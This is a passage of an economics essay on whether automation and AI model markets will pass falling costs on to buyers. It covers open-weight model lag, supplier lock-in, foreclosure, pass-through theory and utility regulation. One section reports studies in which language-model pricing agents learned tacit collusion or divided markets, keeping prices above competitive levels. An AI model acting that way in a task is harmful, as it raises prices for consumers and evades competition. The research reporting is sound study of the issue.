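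They also doubt that most customers need the very best model. A tax authority can already use AI to find suspicious returns, but officials must justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a cleverer model helps only a little with that. This argument applies to organisations where people still make the decisions, so it weakens as automation becomes almost complete.

Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, base their case on Bertrand competition, the standard economic model of price wars. Suppose two companies sell the same AI service and each spends $1 on computing per job. If one charges $2, the other can take all its customers by charging $1.99, and the undercutting continues until both charge $1. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit the theory unusually well. Rival models perform similarly, cost similar amounts to make and run, and work equally well wherever the customer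 is. Companies can change prices freely, and customers can switch easily by using software that sends each request to the model they choose.

But a price of $1 leaves nothing to pay for training, so some developers will run out of money as long as each new model costs billions. The price war that Narayanan and Kapur describe could therefore lead to the concentration that Korinek and Vipra worry about. Narayanan and Kapur expect the training race to slow down eventually. Costs would then come mostly from running models, and several suppliers could survive on thin margins.

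They also calculate that, at a net profit margin of 5%, the AI industry would need revenue of $16–32 trillion a year, up to a quarter of world output, to recover an investment of $4–8 trillion over five years. This is probably far too high. Net profit already excludes the cost of equipment as it wears out, so the calculation counts much of the investment twice. J.P. Morgan, cited by Brookings, estimates that $650 billion a year in revenue would give investors a 10% return on about $5 trillion.

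### Falling prices and uncertain margins

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected old price lists and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it needed to complete a standard test. They estimated that, among the models that offered the best value, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

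To find out how much of the fall in AI prices came from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately. Anyone can run such a model, so its price should already be close to cost, and any further fall should come from better technology. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster than those of open-weight models. But among models with mid-range scores on a science test, closed-model prices dropped suddenly while open-weight prices did not, and the researchers suspect that competition caused the drop. Better chips and software probably explain most of the overall fall, and software alone cut costs by a factor of about three each year.

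Markups can be high even when prices are falling. If a supplier's cost falls from $10 to $1 and its price from $12 to $2, customers pay 83% less, but its markup (price divided by cost) rises from 1.2 to 2.

Customers who always want the best model have gained much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years and that of the middle class every 1.55 years, but flagship prices have not fallen steadily. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant because buyers kept moving to better models. How far the cost of automation falls may therefore depend on whether a bakery, for example, can run on last year's AI or must rent the newest model to compete with other bakeries.

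There is much less evidence on suppliers' profits. In May 2026, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, about $559 million, a margin of 5%. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that the company expected to return to losses later in the year and that its accounting methods were unclear. The low margin could reflect hard competition, but Anthropic could also have a high markup and be spending most of the proceeds on its next model.

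Current prices may also be a poor guide to future ones. Most developers charge every customer the same rate per token. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* interprets this as a sign that sellers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit.

### How close open-weight models are

Open-weight models can limit the price of closed ones only if they are good enough to replace them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score and the day the open model's weights became public.

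| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights became public |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The lag of open models grows until the next open release. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

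These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, which probably explains part of the difference. Raschka also points out that developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

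Even a good open model does not win every customer. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Nearly all buyers would take the discount if they saw the open and closed models as equivalent. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, concludes that closed models keep their pricing power for the most important work.

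The best open model is no longer especially cheap. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Now that the weights are public, other companies can run the model and undercut Moonshot. More than twenty companies already compete to serve some open models.

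This limit on prices lasts only as long as somebody pays to train new open models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that Europe and other middle powers fund a shared open model and keep it one or two steps behind the frontier. It would serve as ordinary infrastructure in good times and give businesses an alternative if a dominant supplier rationed access or tried to lock them in. They think staying slightly behind is affordable, and point out that private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States but only $12.4 billion in China, where companies make many of the leading open models.

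One reader, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory, objected that Chinese open models seemed to be falling further behind in independent tests, and said Europe should build more computing capacity instead. This was before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the shortest lag in Raschka's list. Another reader asked why Europe should join a business that, according to the essay, is likely to be unprofitable. The answer must be that the model need not make money, because its purpose is to restrain the prices and conduct of the companies that do.

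### Selling finished work and personal agents

If AI models become a commodity, developers can still earn good margins on the products they build with them. Narayanan and Kapur think this is developers' most likely route to lasting profit, and that developers are already taking it. ChatGPT, a finished product, has long brought OpenAI more revenue than selling model access to other companies. Business software has kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because customers find it hard to replace.

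Some developers also send their own engineers to work inside a customer's business, or form partnerships with consulting firms. The engineers learn how the customer handles orders or complaints and rebuild the process around the developer's AI. Another supplier would then have to learn the customer's process for itself. Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree that whoever reorganises the work will earn much of the profit, but they expect the firms that use AI to do most of the reorganising.

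The most ambitious product is the "digital worker", an AI agent that takes on a role in a company much as an employee would. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major developer. A supplier of digital workers competes for everything businesses spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. The agent also picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which customers pay late and which manager must approve a refund. Narayanan and Kapur warn that if the company cannot move that knowledge to another system, it effectively cannot replace the agent.

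In principle, a developer could then charge for results, such as a fee for each complaint resolved or a share of the money saved. The price would depend on what the work is worth to the customer, and a fall in computing costs would not automatically lower it. Narayanan and Kapur think developers are unlikely to charge this way soon because results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate. For example, a customer could put five problems into one complaint, or a developer could close complaints without solving them.

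Personal agents could give suppliers a similar position between households and shops. Such an agent might know a family's tastes, read its messages, compare offers and pay its bills. If most families let their agents choose their bread, a bakery could sell to those families only if the agents picked it. The AI supplier could charge bakeries for recommendations or favour a bakery of its own. In *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, announced a report on large companies' control of AI agents.

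An agent that worked only for the family would have the opposite effect, because it could compare a hundred bakeries in seconds and make it easier to leave any of them. The effect therefore depends largely on who pays for the agent and whether families can take its records with them when they change supplier.

### What makes a supplier hard to leave

A customer's own data is probably its strongest tie to an AI supplier. A business that uses an AI system for years builds up saved conversations, searchable documents, custom instructions and tests of whether the system works properly. It might replace the model in an afternoon but need months to rebuild the rest. But AI developers do not control all of this material. Much of it is stored in older business software such as Salesforce and SAP, and open standards could let customers connect it to any model.

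Contracts can also make it expensive to leave a supplier. A supplier can offer discounts for a commitment of several years, or sell prepaid credits that the customer loses by leaving. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that these tactics will last, because large buyers can negotiate for the right to leave and competition authorities can easily read the contracts.

Microsoft bundles its AI assistant with office software that many firms already pay for, and Google does the same. A separate assistant then has to compete with one that seems to cost nothing extra. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable office suites, so bundling may strengthen the older technology companies more than the newer AI developers.

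A product also becomes harder to leave when other companies build on it, as they did with Windows. AI developers have had little success with this so far. According to Narayanan and Kapur, OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to become an important marketplace.

People also get used to particular systems. Staff learn how to get good results from one supplier's agents and may lose the ability to do the work without them. Some users become attached to a model's manner, and their protests led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after withdrawing it. Trust matters most where quality is hard to judge. A client who cannot tell good legal advice from bad, even afterwards, may stay with a familiar AI adviser even if a cheaper one is just as good.

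Buying patterns already suggest some loyalty to AI suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of these still gave over 90% of their work to one model. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, the customers who switched to it came mostly from older Sonnet models. This is not direct evidence that customers are locked in, because they may stay with a supplier whose models suit them best.

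Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the top model usually kept its place for only a few months. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so customers elsewhere probably switch less often.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A developer that sells both models and applications can put other application companies at a disadvantage by refusing to serve them, giving them slower service or delaying their access to new models. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra note that this gave them an advantage over their competitors.

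Prices can have the same effect as refusing to supply a rival. Suppose a developer charges a rival $10 per job to use its model and sells its own application for $11 per job. Computing costs the developer $4 per job, and running either application costs another $3. The developer earns $4 per job, but the rival loses $2 per job if it matches the developer's price, even though its application is just as efficient.

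Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product or service without approval. Brookings argues that this could cover a coding, legal or financial application as well as a rival model. The terms it quotes from Google and OpenAI are narrower and forbid developing competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares of RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information services to those professions, fell sharply.

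Anthropic has cut off other companies' access to Claude at least three times. In 2025, it cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That August, it cut off OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before the launch of GPT-5. In January 2026, it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model.

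OpenAI and xAI were rival developers rather than application companies that depended on Claude. Windsurf comes closest to a case of a supplier cutting off a customer to take over its market, because Anthropic was promoting Claude Code to the same customers at the time, but Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI could also explain the cutoff. Cursor, an obvious target, still had about a third of the leading tools' market in early 2026. These cases show that suppliers do withdraw access, but they are weak evidence that suppliers regularly do so to take over their customers' markets.

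Brookings thinks refusing service to an application company would often fail today, since the company could move to another developer or a Chinese open-weight model. Refusal would work better if the few leading developers all adopted the same policy and open models fell behind. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the underlying models will determine whether large developers or independent entrepreneurs build future applications.

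### A lead that grows by itself

An AI developer with the best internal model can use it to make faster progress on the next one, which then speeds up later work. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It gives the developer a lasting lead only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its developer gains a large monopoly.

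Narayanan and Kapur think such a break with the past is highly implausible, though they leave most of their argument to a longer paper. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

AI already wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, and no developer has since left the others far behind, which is some evidence against a runaway lead. But AI that helps human programmers may be a poor guide to AI that does the research itself. The limited supply of chips could also hold back a leader, because a better model does not immediately give its owner more of TSMC's output.

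If AI speeds up research, the same lag will put a rival much further behind. At five times the present pace, a rival three months behind would lack progress that now takes fifteen months. The leader could also keep its best model for its own use, which would prevent rivals from training their own models on its answers, as they often do with released models.

### Takeovers after a bust

A collapse in the AI industry could also make the dominant firms stronger. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that these firms could absorb their rivals in a collapse like those of the railways, unless regulators act first. Developers that depend on outside investors would run short of money, while companies with other large businesses could keep going. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies' wealth already lets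 them bear losses in AI until the long-term gains arrive.

Large companies have absorbed smaller developers even during the boom. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in all three. Such deals can remove a competitor without a formal merger, and regulators have begun to examine them.

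A bust would not necessarily leave technology companies in control of everything. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* raises the possibility of consolidation, but also that open-weight models might survive for others to build on. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares a possible crash with the telecoms bust after the late-1990s fibre boom, and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could cheaply buy assets such as buildings and power connections, which they might then rent to any developer.

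A bust's effect on competition depends partly on what the failed companies leave behind. People could keep using the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but funding for new ones could end. If the surviving developers kept improving their closed models, the gap between closed and open models would grow from months to years, and the old open models would do less and less to hold down prices.

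## How much of a fall in costs reaches buyers

Even if AI keeps getting cheaper as quickly as it has recently, the firms that use it still decide what to charge for bread, coats or insurance. Pass-through is how much the price buyers pay changes when a firm's costs change. When costs fall, the price cut can be close to zero or larger than the saving.

### One product with one, two or thirty sellers

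Suppose the people of a region would take 100 coats a day if coats were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Then *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number of coats sold per day. Automation cuts the marginal cost of a coat from $60 to $10.

A single seller has to lower the price of all its coats to sell one more a day. Its revenue from *Q* coats is (100 − *Q*) × *Q* dollars, so one more coat adds about 100 − 2*Q* dollars, and profit is highest where this equals the marginal cost. If each coat costs $60 to make, the seller makes 20 a day and charges $80. If each costs $10, it makes 45 and charges $55. The cost has fallen by $50 and the price by $25, so pass-through is 50%. If the cost fell to zero, the seller would still charge $50, because any other price would bring in less revenue.

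Now suppose *N* identical firms each decide how many coats to make, and the price settles where all the coats sell. Economists call this Cournot competition. A firm that makes an extra coat still pushes the price down, but its rivals bear part of the loss, so the firms together make more coats than a single seller would. The price is

*P* = (100 + *N* × cost)/(*N* + 1)

and pass-through is *N*/(*N* + 1).

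| Sellers | Price at a cost of $60 | Price at a cost of $10 | Pass-through | Buyers' gain for each $1 of extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80.00 | $55.00 | 50% | $0.50 |
| 2 | $73.30 | $40.00 | 67% | $1.00 |
| 30 | $61.30 | $12.90 | 97% | $15.00 |

The last column follows from formulas in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012), which extends the theory of who bears a tax to markets with few sellers. Buyers' gain is the increase in the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. With one seller, profit rises from $400 to $2,025 a day, and buyers gain about $810 a day.

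Markups rise in all three cases even though buyers gain. The markup goes from 1.3 to 5.5 with a single seller and from 1.02 to 1.29 with thirty sellers.

### How the answer depends on demand and rivalry

The coat example assumes that demand follows a straight line. Suppose instead that a 1% rise in price always loses the seller 4% of its sales, which economists call a constant elasticity of 4. A single seller then charges 4/3 of its marginal cost, so its price falls by the same percentage as its cost. The coat's price falls from $80 to $13.30, a larger drop than the $50 saving in cost.

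Before automation, these two markets look the same. In both, the cost is $60, the price is $80 and a 1% price rise loses about 4% of sales. After automation, one seller charges $55 and the other about $13. Weyl and Fabinger show that how much of a cost change a monopolist passes on to buyers depends on the curvature of demand, which is hard to measure far from current prices.

The straight-line demand curve is probably more realistic for most household goods. With a constant elasticity of 4, cutting the price of coats to one-sixth of its old level would make people buy 1,296 times as many, far more than they could use. Constant elasticity may be more realistic for something like computing, where people keep finding new uses as prices fall.

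How much of a fall in costs reaches buyers depends as much on competition between sellers as on demand. In Bertrand's model of competition, two firms selling identical coats undercut each other until the price equals the cost of making a coat. If automation lowers that cost from $60 to $10 for both firms, the price also falls from $60 to $10, and buyers get the whole saving.

But this only works if both sellers have the new machines. If only one has them, its rival cannot sell below $60 without losing money. The automated firm then charges $55, the price that a monopolist with its costs would choose, and takes the whole market. Buyers get only $5 of the $50 fall in costs. An AI developer that kept its best model for its own coat business could be in this position.

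### Fixed costs and the number of survivors

The number of sellers depends partly on fixed costs. Suppose an automated coat factory has a fixed cost of $1,000 a day and spends another $10 on each coat. Two firms would each earn $900 a day before paying the fixed cost, so each would lose $100. Only one firm can survive, charging $55 a coat and making a profit of $1,025 a day.

A regulator could set a much lower price without bankrupting the firm. The firm breaks even when its margin on each coat, multiplied by the number it sells, equals the fixed cost:

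(*P* − 10) × (100 − *P*) = 1,000

The lowest price that satisfies this is about $23.

If the fixed cost were $100 a day, eight firms could survive and the price would be $20. Eight firms could also survive with the $1,000 fixed cost if the region had ten times as many buyers. Thirty firms could survive in the original region only if the fixed cost were no more than about $8.40 a day.

Automation often replaces running costs with fixed ones. Suppose that before automation, small workshops made coats for $60 each and paid a fixed cost of $25 a day. Seven workshops could survive, charging $65 a coat, just enough to cover their costs. One automated factory then replaces all seven as the region's only supplier. Its average cost, including the fixed cost, is about $32 a coat, but it charges $55, so average cost has fallen by $33 and the price by only $10. The workshops could come back if the factory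 charged more than $65 and someone still had the tools and skills, but the factory makes more money by charging $55.

An investor who expected a price war would not build a second factory either, so the first could keep charging $55.

Continuations' *Modeling The AGI Economy* describes a simulation of a whole automated economy with Cournot competition. With thirty firms, prices fall dramatically. With two firms and a 40% tax that funds transfers to people on low incomes, inequality shrinks but prices stay high, so part of the transfers ends up as monopoly profit. According to the post, an AI wrote the code and it may contain bugs, so the results are only an illustration. The user sets the number of firms with a slider, whereas in the coat example fixed costs and market size determine it.

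### Estimates from shops and petrol pumps

Large firms seem to pass on less of a change in their own costs than small ones. Burya and Mishra (2022) used Nielsen's records of retail sales and found that customers are slower to leave large firms than small ones when prices rise, and that a firm's pass-through declines as its market share grows. Theory does not guarantee this pattern, as the monopolist with constant-elasticity demand shows.

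Cost increases also reach buyers more reliably than cost cuts. In *Pumps and Plates*, Nguyen and Thevenot (2026) studied how changes in world prices of petrol, diesel, wheat and rice affected retail prices in many countries over two decades. On average, only part of a change reached retail prices, and fuel prices adjusted more fully and quickly than food prices. Retail prices were more likely to follow a rise in world prices than a fall. This is discouraging because automation would affect prices by lowering costs, although taxes and price controls may explain some of the difference between rises and falls.

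When costs change, the prices of cheap and expensive versions of a product can change by different percentages. According to NBER's *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation*, the economist Kunal Sangani used sales data from more than 30,000 food retailers between 2006 and 2023 and traced this to firms raising prices by similar dollar amounts across versions. If shops add 50 cents to every bag of coffee, for example, a $5 bag goes up by 10% and a $10 bag by 5%. If firms passed on savings the same way, automation would cut the prices of cheaper versions by the largest percentages, which would help poorer households most.

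These studies are a weak guide to a fall in cost from $60 to $10. The price of wheat moves up and down, and it changes for every baker at about the same time. Automation could cut costs permanently and by much more, and one firm could have it years before the others.

### Software that learns to keep prices high

Firms that compete every day have another way to keep their cost savings. If each expects its rivals to answer a price cut with a price war, all may prefer to keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when there is no agreement between the firms. It requires firms to watch their rivals closely and react quickly, which software does well.

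*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude by themselves. It simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, then used the resulting profit to update the estimate for the price it had chosen. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

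The researchers measured the outcome as

(profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs reached 0.7 to 0.9. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. With settings that gave little weight to future profits, most of the effect disappeared, as the theory of collusion predicts.

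In a typical setting, these programs had to learn for 850,000 periods before they settled down. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents nearly the same market for 300 periods and instructed them in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for the next period. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, but rose less when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, although the agents could already state this when asked.

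The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The agent charged more. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits were about 0.43 on Calvano and colleagues' scale, which is lower than a cartel would earn but much higher than ordinary competitors would earn.

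Both experiments used goods that differ slightly, which softens competition. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested identical goods, where the cheaper seller wins every customer and theory predicts that two sellers are enough to bring the price down to marginal cost. Most ordinary learning programs did end up near marginal cost. Language-model agents could keep prices well above it if they set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices. When they saw only summaries of their own results and updated their prices every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell close to cost. Further tests with slightly different goods suggested that this drop was mainly due to the change in what information the agents saw.

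One of these agents faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a period without sales. By the third period, the agent was matching the program's price. Each time the prices matched, the two split the customers, so the program made a sale and raised its price again. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes language models that did this when selling several goods. Such division may matter more in an economy where the same few companies could each make almost anything.

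### Do these results apply to real markets?

In real markets, rivals differ from one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences would stop language models from keeping prices high, by varying how far ahead each agent planned and whether it could see its rival's past prices.

| Two competing agents | Price above the competitive level, DeepSeek-R1 | Same, GPT-5-mini |
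|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 36% |
| One with less data | 7% | 42% |

Differences between sellers help buyers, but the newer model's prices stayed high despite them. This part of the study had only five runs per case. A difference in size between two versions of DeepSeek-R1 hardly lowered prices, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

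Adding sellers also lowered prices, but only from the fourth onward. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three DeepSeek-R1 agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. If this holds more widely, eight coat factories would probably be too many to keep prices high, and the risk would be in markets where fixed costs leave room for only two to four firms. The simulations leave out newcomers, but few would enter such markets anyway.

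Keppo and colleagues also found a large effect from simply telling the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. Pairs with the same data then priced close to marginal cost. Firms have little reason to add such an instruction, and outsiders would struggle to check whether they had.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. If the software had simply been better at finding the most profitable price, stations without competitors should have gained too. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In a 2020 version of the study,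 the increase was 28% in areas where there were two stations and both adopted it. The percentage rise in the price of petrol would be much smaller, since the margin is only a small part of the price.

Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that landlords' pricing software makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower them in a downturn. Some theoretical models also suggest that better forecasts give cartel members an incentive to undercut the cartel's price when they expect high demand. These benefits are compatible with the German findings, because software can follow demand more closely and still raise the average margin.

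### A different price for every buyer

The only coat seller charges everyone $55 because it cannot tell who would pay more. If it knew the most each person would pay and could charge that, it would sell 90 coats a day at prices from about $100 down to $10. Firms in a perfectly competitive market would sell the same number, so nobody who valued a coat above its cost would go without one. But the seller's profit before fixed costs would double to $4,050, and buyers would gain nothing.

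Real sellers know less than this. Suppose the seller can only pick out the people who would pay more than $70. It charges them $70 and everyone else $40. Fifteen people a day who would not have paid $55 can now buy a coat, and fifteen others pay $15 less than before. The thirty people charged $70 pay $15 more. Buyers' gain falls from about $1,010 to $900 a day.

Personalised prices do less harm where sellers compete. If two firms with the same costs both want a customer, neither can charge much more than $10, however much it knows about that customer. Data can even help buyers if firms use it to offer discounts to their rivals' customers. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bimpikis and co-authors showing that limiting competing firms' access to consumer data can hurt consumers.

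AI makes it cheaper to estimate what each person would pay. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, though this does not necessarily mean that each passenger sees a different fare. A family's personal AI agent would hold far more information about the family than an airline does. If the agent's supplier shared that information with a dominant seller, the seller could charge the family more whenever the family's income rose.

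### What stays scarce

Competition cannot make everything cheap. Weyl and Fabinger give the standard formula for pass-through in a perfectly competitive market:

pass-through = 1/(1 + elasticity of demand/elasticity of supply)

If producers can expand output without limit at the same cost per unit, the elasticity of supply is infinite and buyers get the whole saving. If supply is fixed, its elasticity is zero and buyers get none of it.

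Land in a popular city is close to the second case. Suppose people will pay $500,000 for a house there, of which $300,000 covers building and $200,000 covers the plot. If robots cut the cost of building to $50,000, competing builders will bid the price of each of the few available plots up to $450,000. The house still costs $500,000, and the landowner receives the whole saving. More competition among builders would not change this, but permission to build taller or good transport to cheaper land would.

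Energy and minerals are also scarce, but people can produce more of them, though slowly or at a rising cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in the cost of minerals would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. An economy without fossil fuels would rely on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and its output would double closer to every two years.

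Binder expects physical goods to become extremely cheap eventually, but more expensive at first, because investors building robots and factories would outbid everyone else for machinery, materials and construction workers. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Demand would also take a long time to satisfy, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. Someone who lost their wages early in such a boom could therefore face rising prices for several years, even with plenty of competition.

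Other things are scarce because people value having what others lack. Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). However many concert halls machines build, only a few hundred people can sit near the stage when a famous singer performs. Some people will also pay extra for a meal cooked by a person, even if a machine cooks just as well. Companies can create this kind of scarcity on purpose. A fashion house might make a handbag for $10 and sell only a thousand a year at $5,000 each. A rival's perfect copy would not bring the price down much, because buyers are paying to own something few other people have.

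## Prices and competition in electricity, telecoms, railways and airlines

A company that builds a power grid, a telephone network or a railway pays a large fixed cost before it sells anything, but can then serve one more customer for very little. Similarly, once an airline has scheduled a flight, an extra passenger adds almost nothing to its costs. An automated coat factory and a company that trains an AI model have the same kind of costs, so electricity, telecoms, railways and airlines are the closest precedent for an economy run by machines. Governments have also tried many ways of organizing these industries, including private monopoly, cartels, price control and open competition.

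These industries differ from an automated economy in three ways. Many of their networks are local. A household can't connect to another city's grid, but a few data centres can serve AI customers all over the world. Technology also changes slowly in most of these industries. A transmission line lasts for decades, while AI of a given ability becomes far cheaper within a year. Finally, a utility sells one simple product. An official can compare the price of a kilowatt-hour from year to year much more easily than the prices of a company that sells coats, legal advice and hip operations. If we judge from these industries, we may therefore overestimate how easily local monopolies would arise under automation and how well regulators would control the monopolies that did arise.

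### Regulating a monopoly's prices

American cities at first granted electricity companies franchises to supply them. A history published by the Cato Institute dates this system from 1879 to 1907, when Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions. Wisconsin's commission could set prices and decide who entered the market, and other states copied it. The commissions came to use rate-of-return regulation, which lets a monopoly cover its costs and earn a fair profit on its investment:

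permitted revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

A utility with running costs of $300 million, depreciation of $50 million and $1 billion of capital may collect $430 million a year if the allowed return on that capital is 8%. If it sells 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 10 cents each.

Economists assumed that state regulation kept electricity prices down until George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this in *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962). About a third of the states did not yet regulate electricity around 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the same years, when the same technology was available to both. After adjusting for incomes, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, they found that regulation made a difference of less than 5% to prices.

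The result encouraged a generation of economists to doubt regulation, but it was wrong. In an essay in Chicago Booth Review (1993), the economist Sam Peltzman explains that Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm. After correcting for these errors, regulation is estimated to have lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant, so it can't prove that early regulation worked, but it is no longer evidence that regulation failed.

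Rate-of-return regulation can also raise costs. Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that it gives a monopoly a reason to use too much capital, so a firm under this rule would replace workers even where machines cost more. Suppose the regulator allows a return of 10%, investors would accept 8%, and a $1 million machine would save $65,000 a year in wages. Raising the money costs $80,000 a year, so an ordinary firm would not buy the machine even if it never wore out. The regulated monopoly can add $100,000 a year to its customers' bills for the investment and has to take off only the $65,000 it saves in wages. Customers pay $35,000 a year more, of which $20,000 is extra profit and $15,000 is waste.

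Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to telephone and telegraph companies, pointed out that the same incentive can lead the monopoly to enter other regulated markets, even at a loss, and that it might drive out other firms there. The effect depends on the regulator allowing a return above what investors require. If the allowed return is below that level, the monopoly invests too little instead. Tests on American power companies in the 1970s gave mixed results.

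Price caps try to avoid this problem by limiting the price instead of the profit. Britain introduced one for British Telecom in 1984, using the formula

permitted percentage change in price = inflation − *X*

If inflation is 4% and *X* is 3, the company may raise its prices by 1%. It keeps any further savings until the next review, usually a few years later, when the regulator can choose a larger *X* and pass the savings on to customers. The company therefore has a reason to cut its costs, but customers depend on the regulator to get a share of these savings.

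Latin American regulators often failed to do so. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) gives figures for Argentina after it privatised its utilities.

| Argentine service | Efficiency gain per year | Change in price per year, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity distribution | 1.0% | −0.75% |
| Gas distribution | 2.9% | −0.8% |
| Water | 6.1% | +1.75% |
| Telephones | 3.9% | −0.6% |

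Electricity customers received most of the gain, but telephone customers received less than a sixth. The government took some of the rest through taxes. *X* is also hard to choose when technology changes quickly. If a regulator expects costs to fall by 3% a year and they fall by half, the company will keep nearly all the savings.

### Electricity after deregulation

Many American states stopped setting the price of generating electricity in the late 1990s. Utilities sold power stations to independent companies, which could charge market prices, while the local wires remained a regulated monopoly. Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, report that independent producers' share of American electricity rose from 1.6% in 1997 to almost 35% in 2012.

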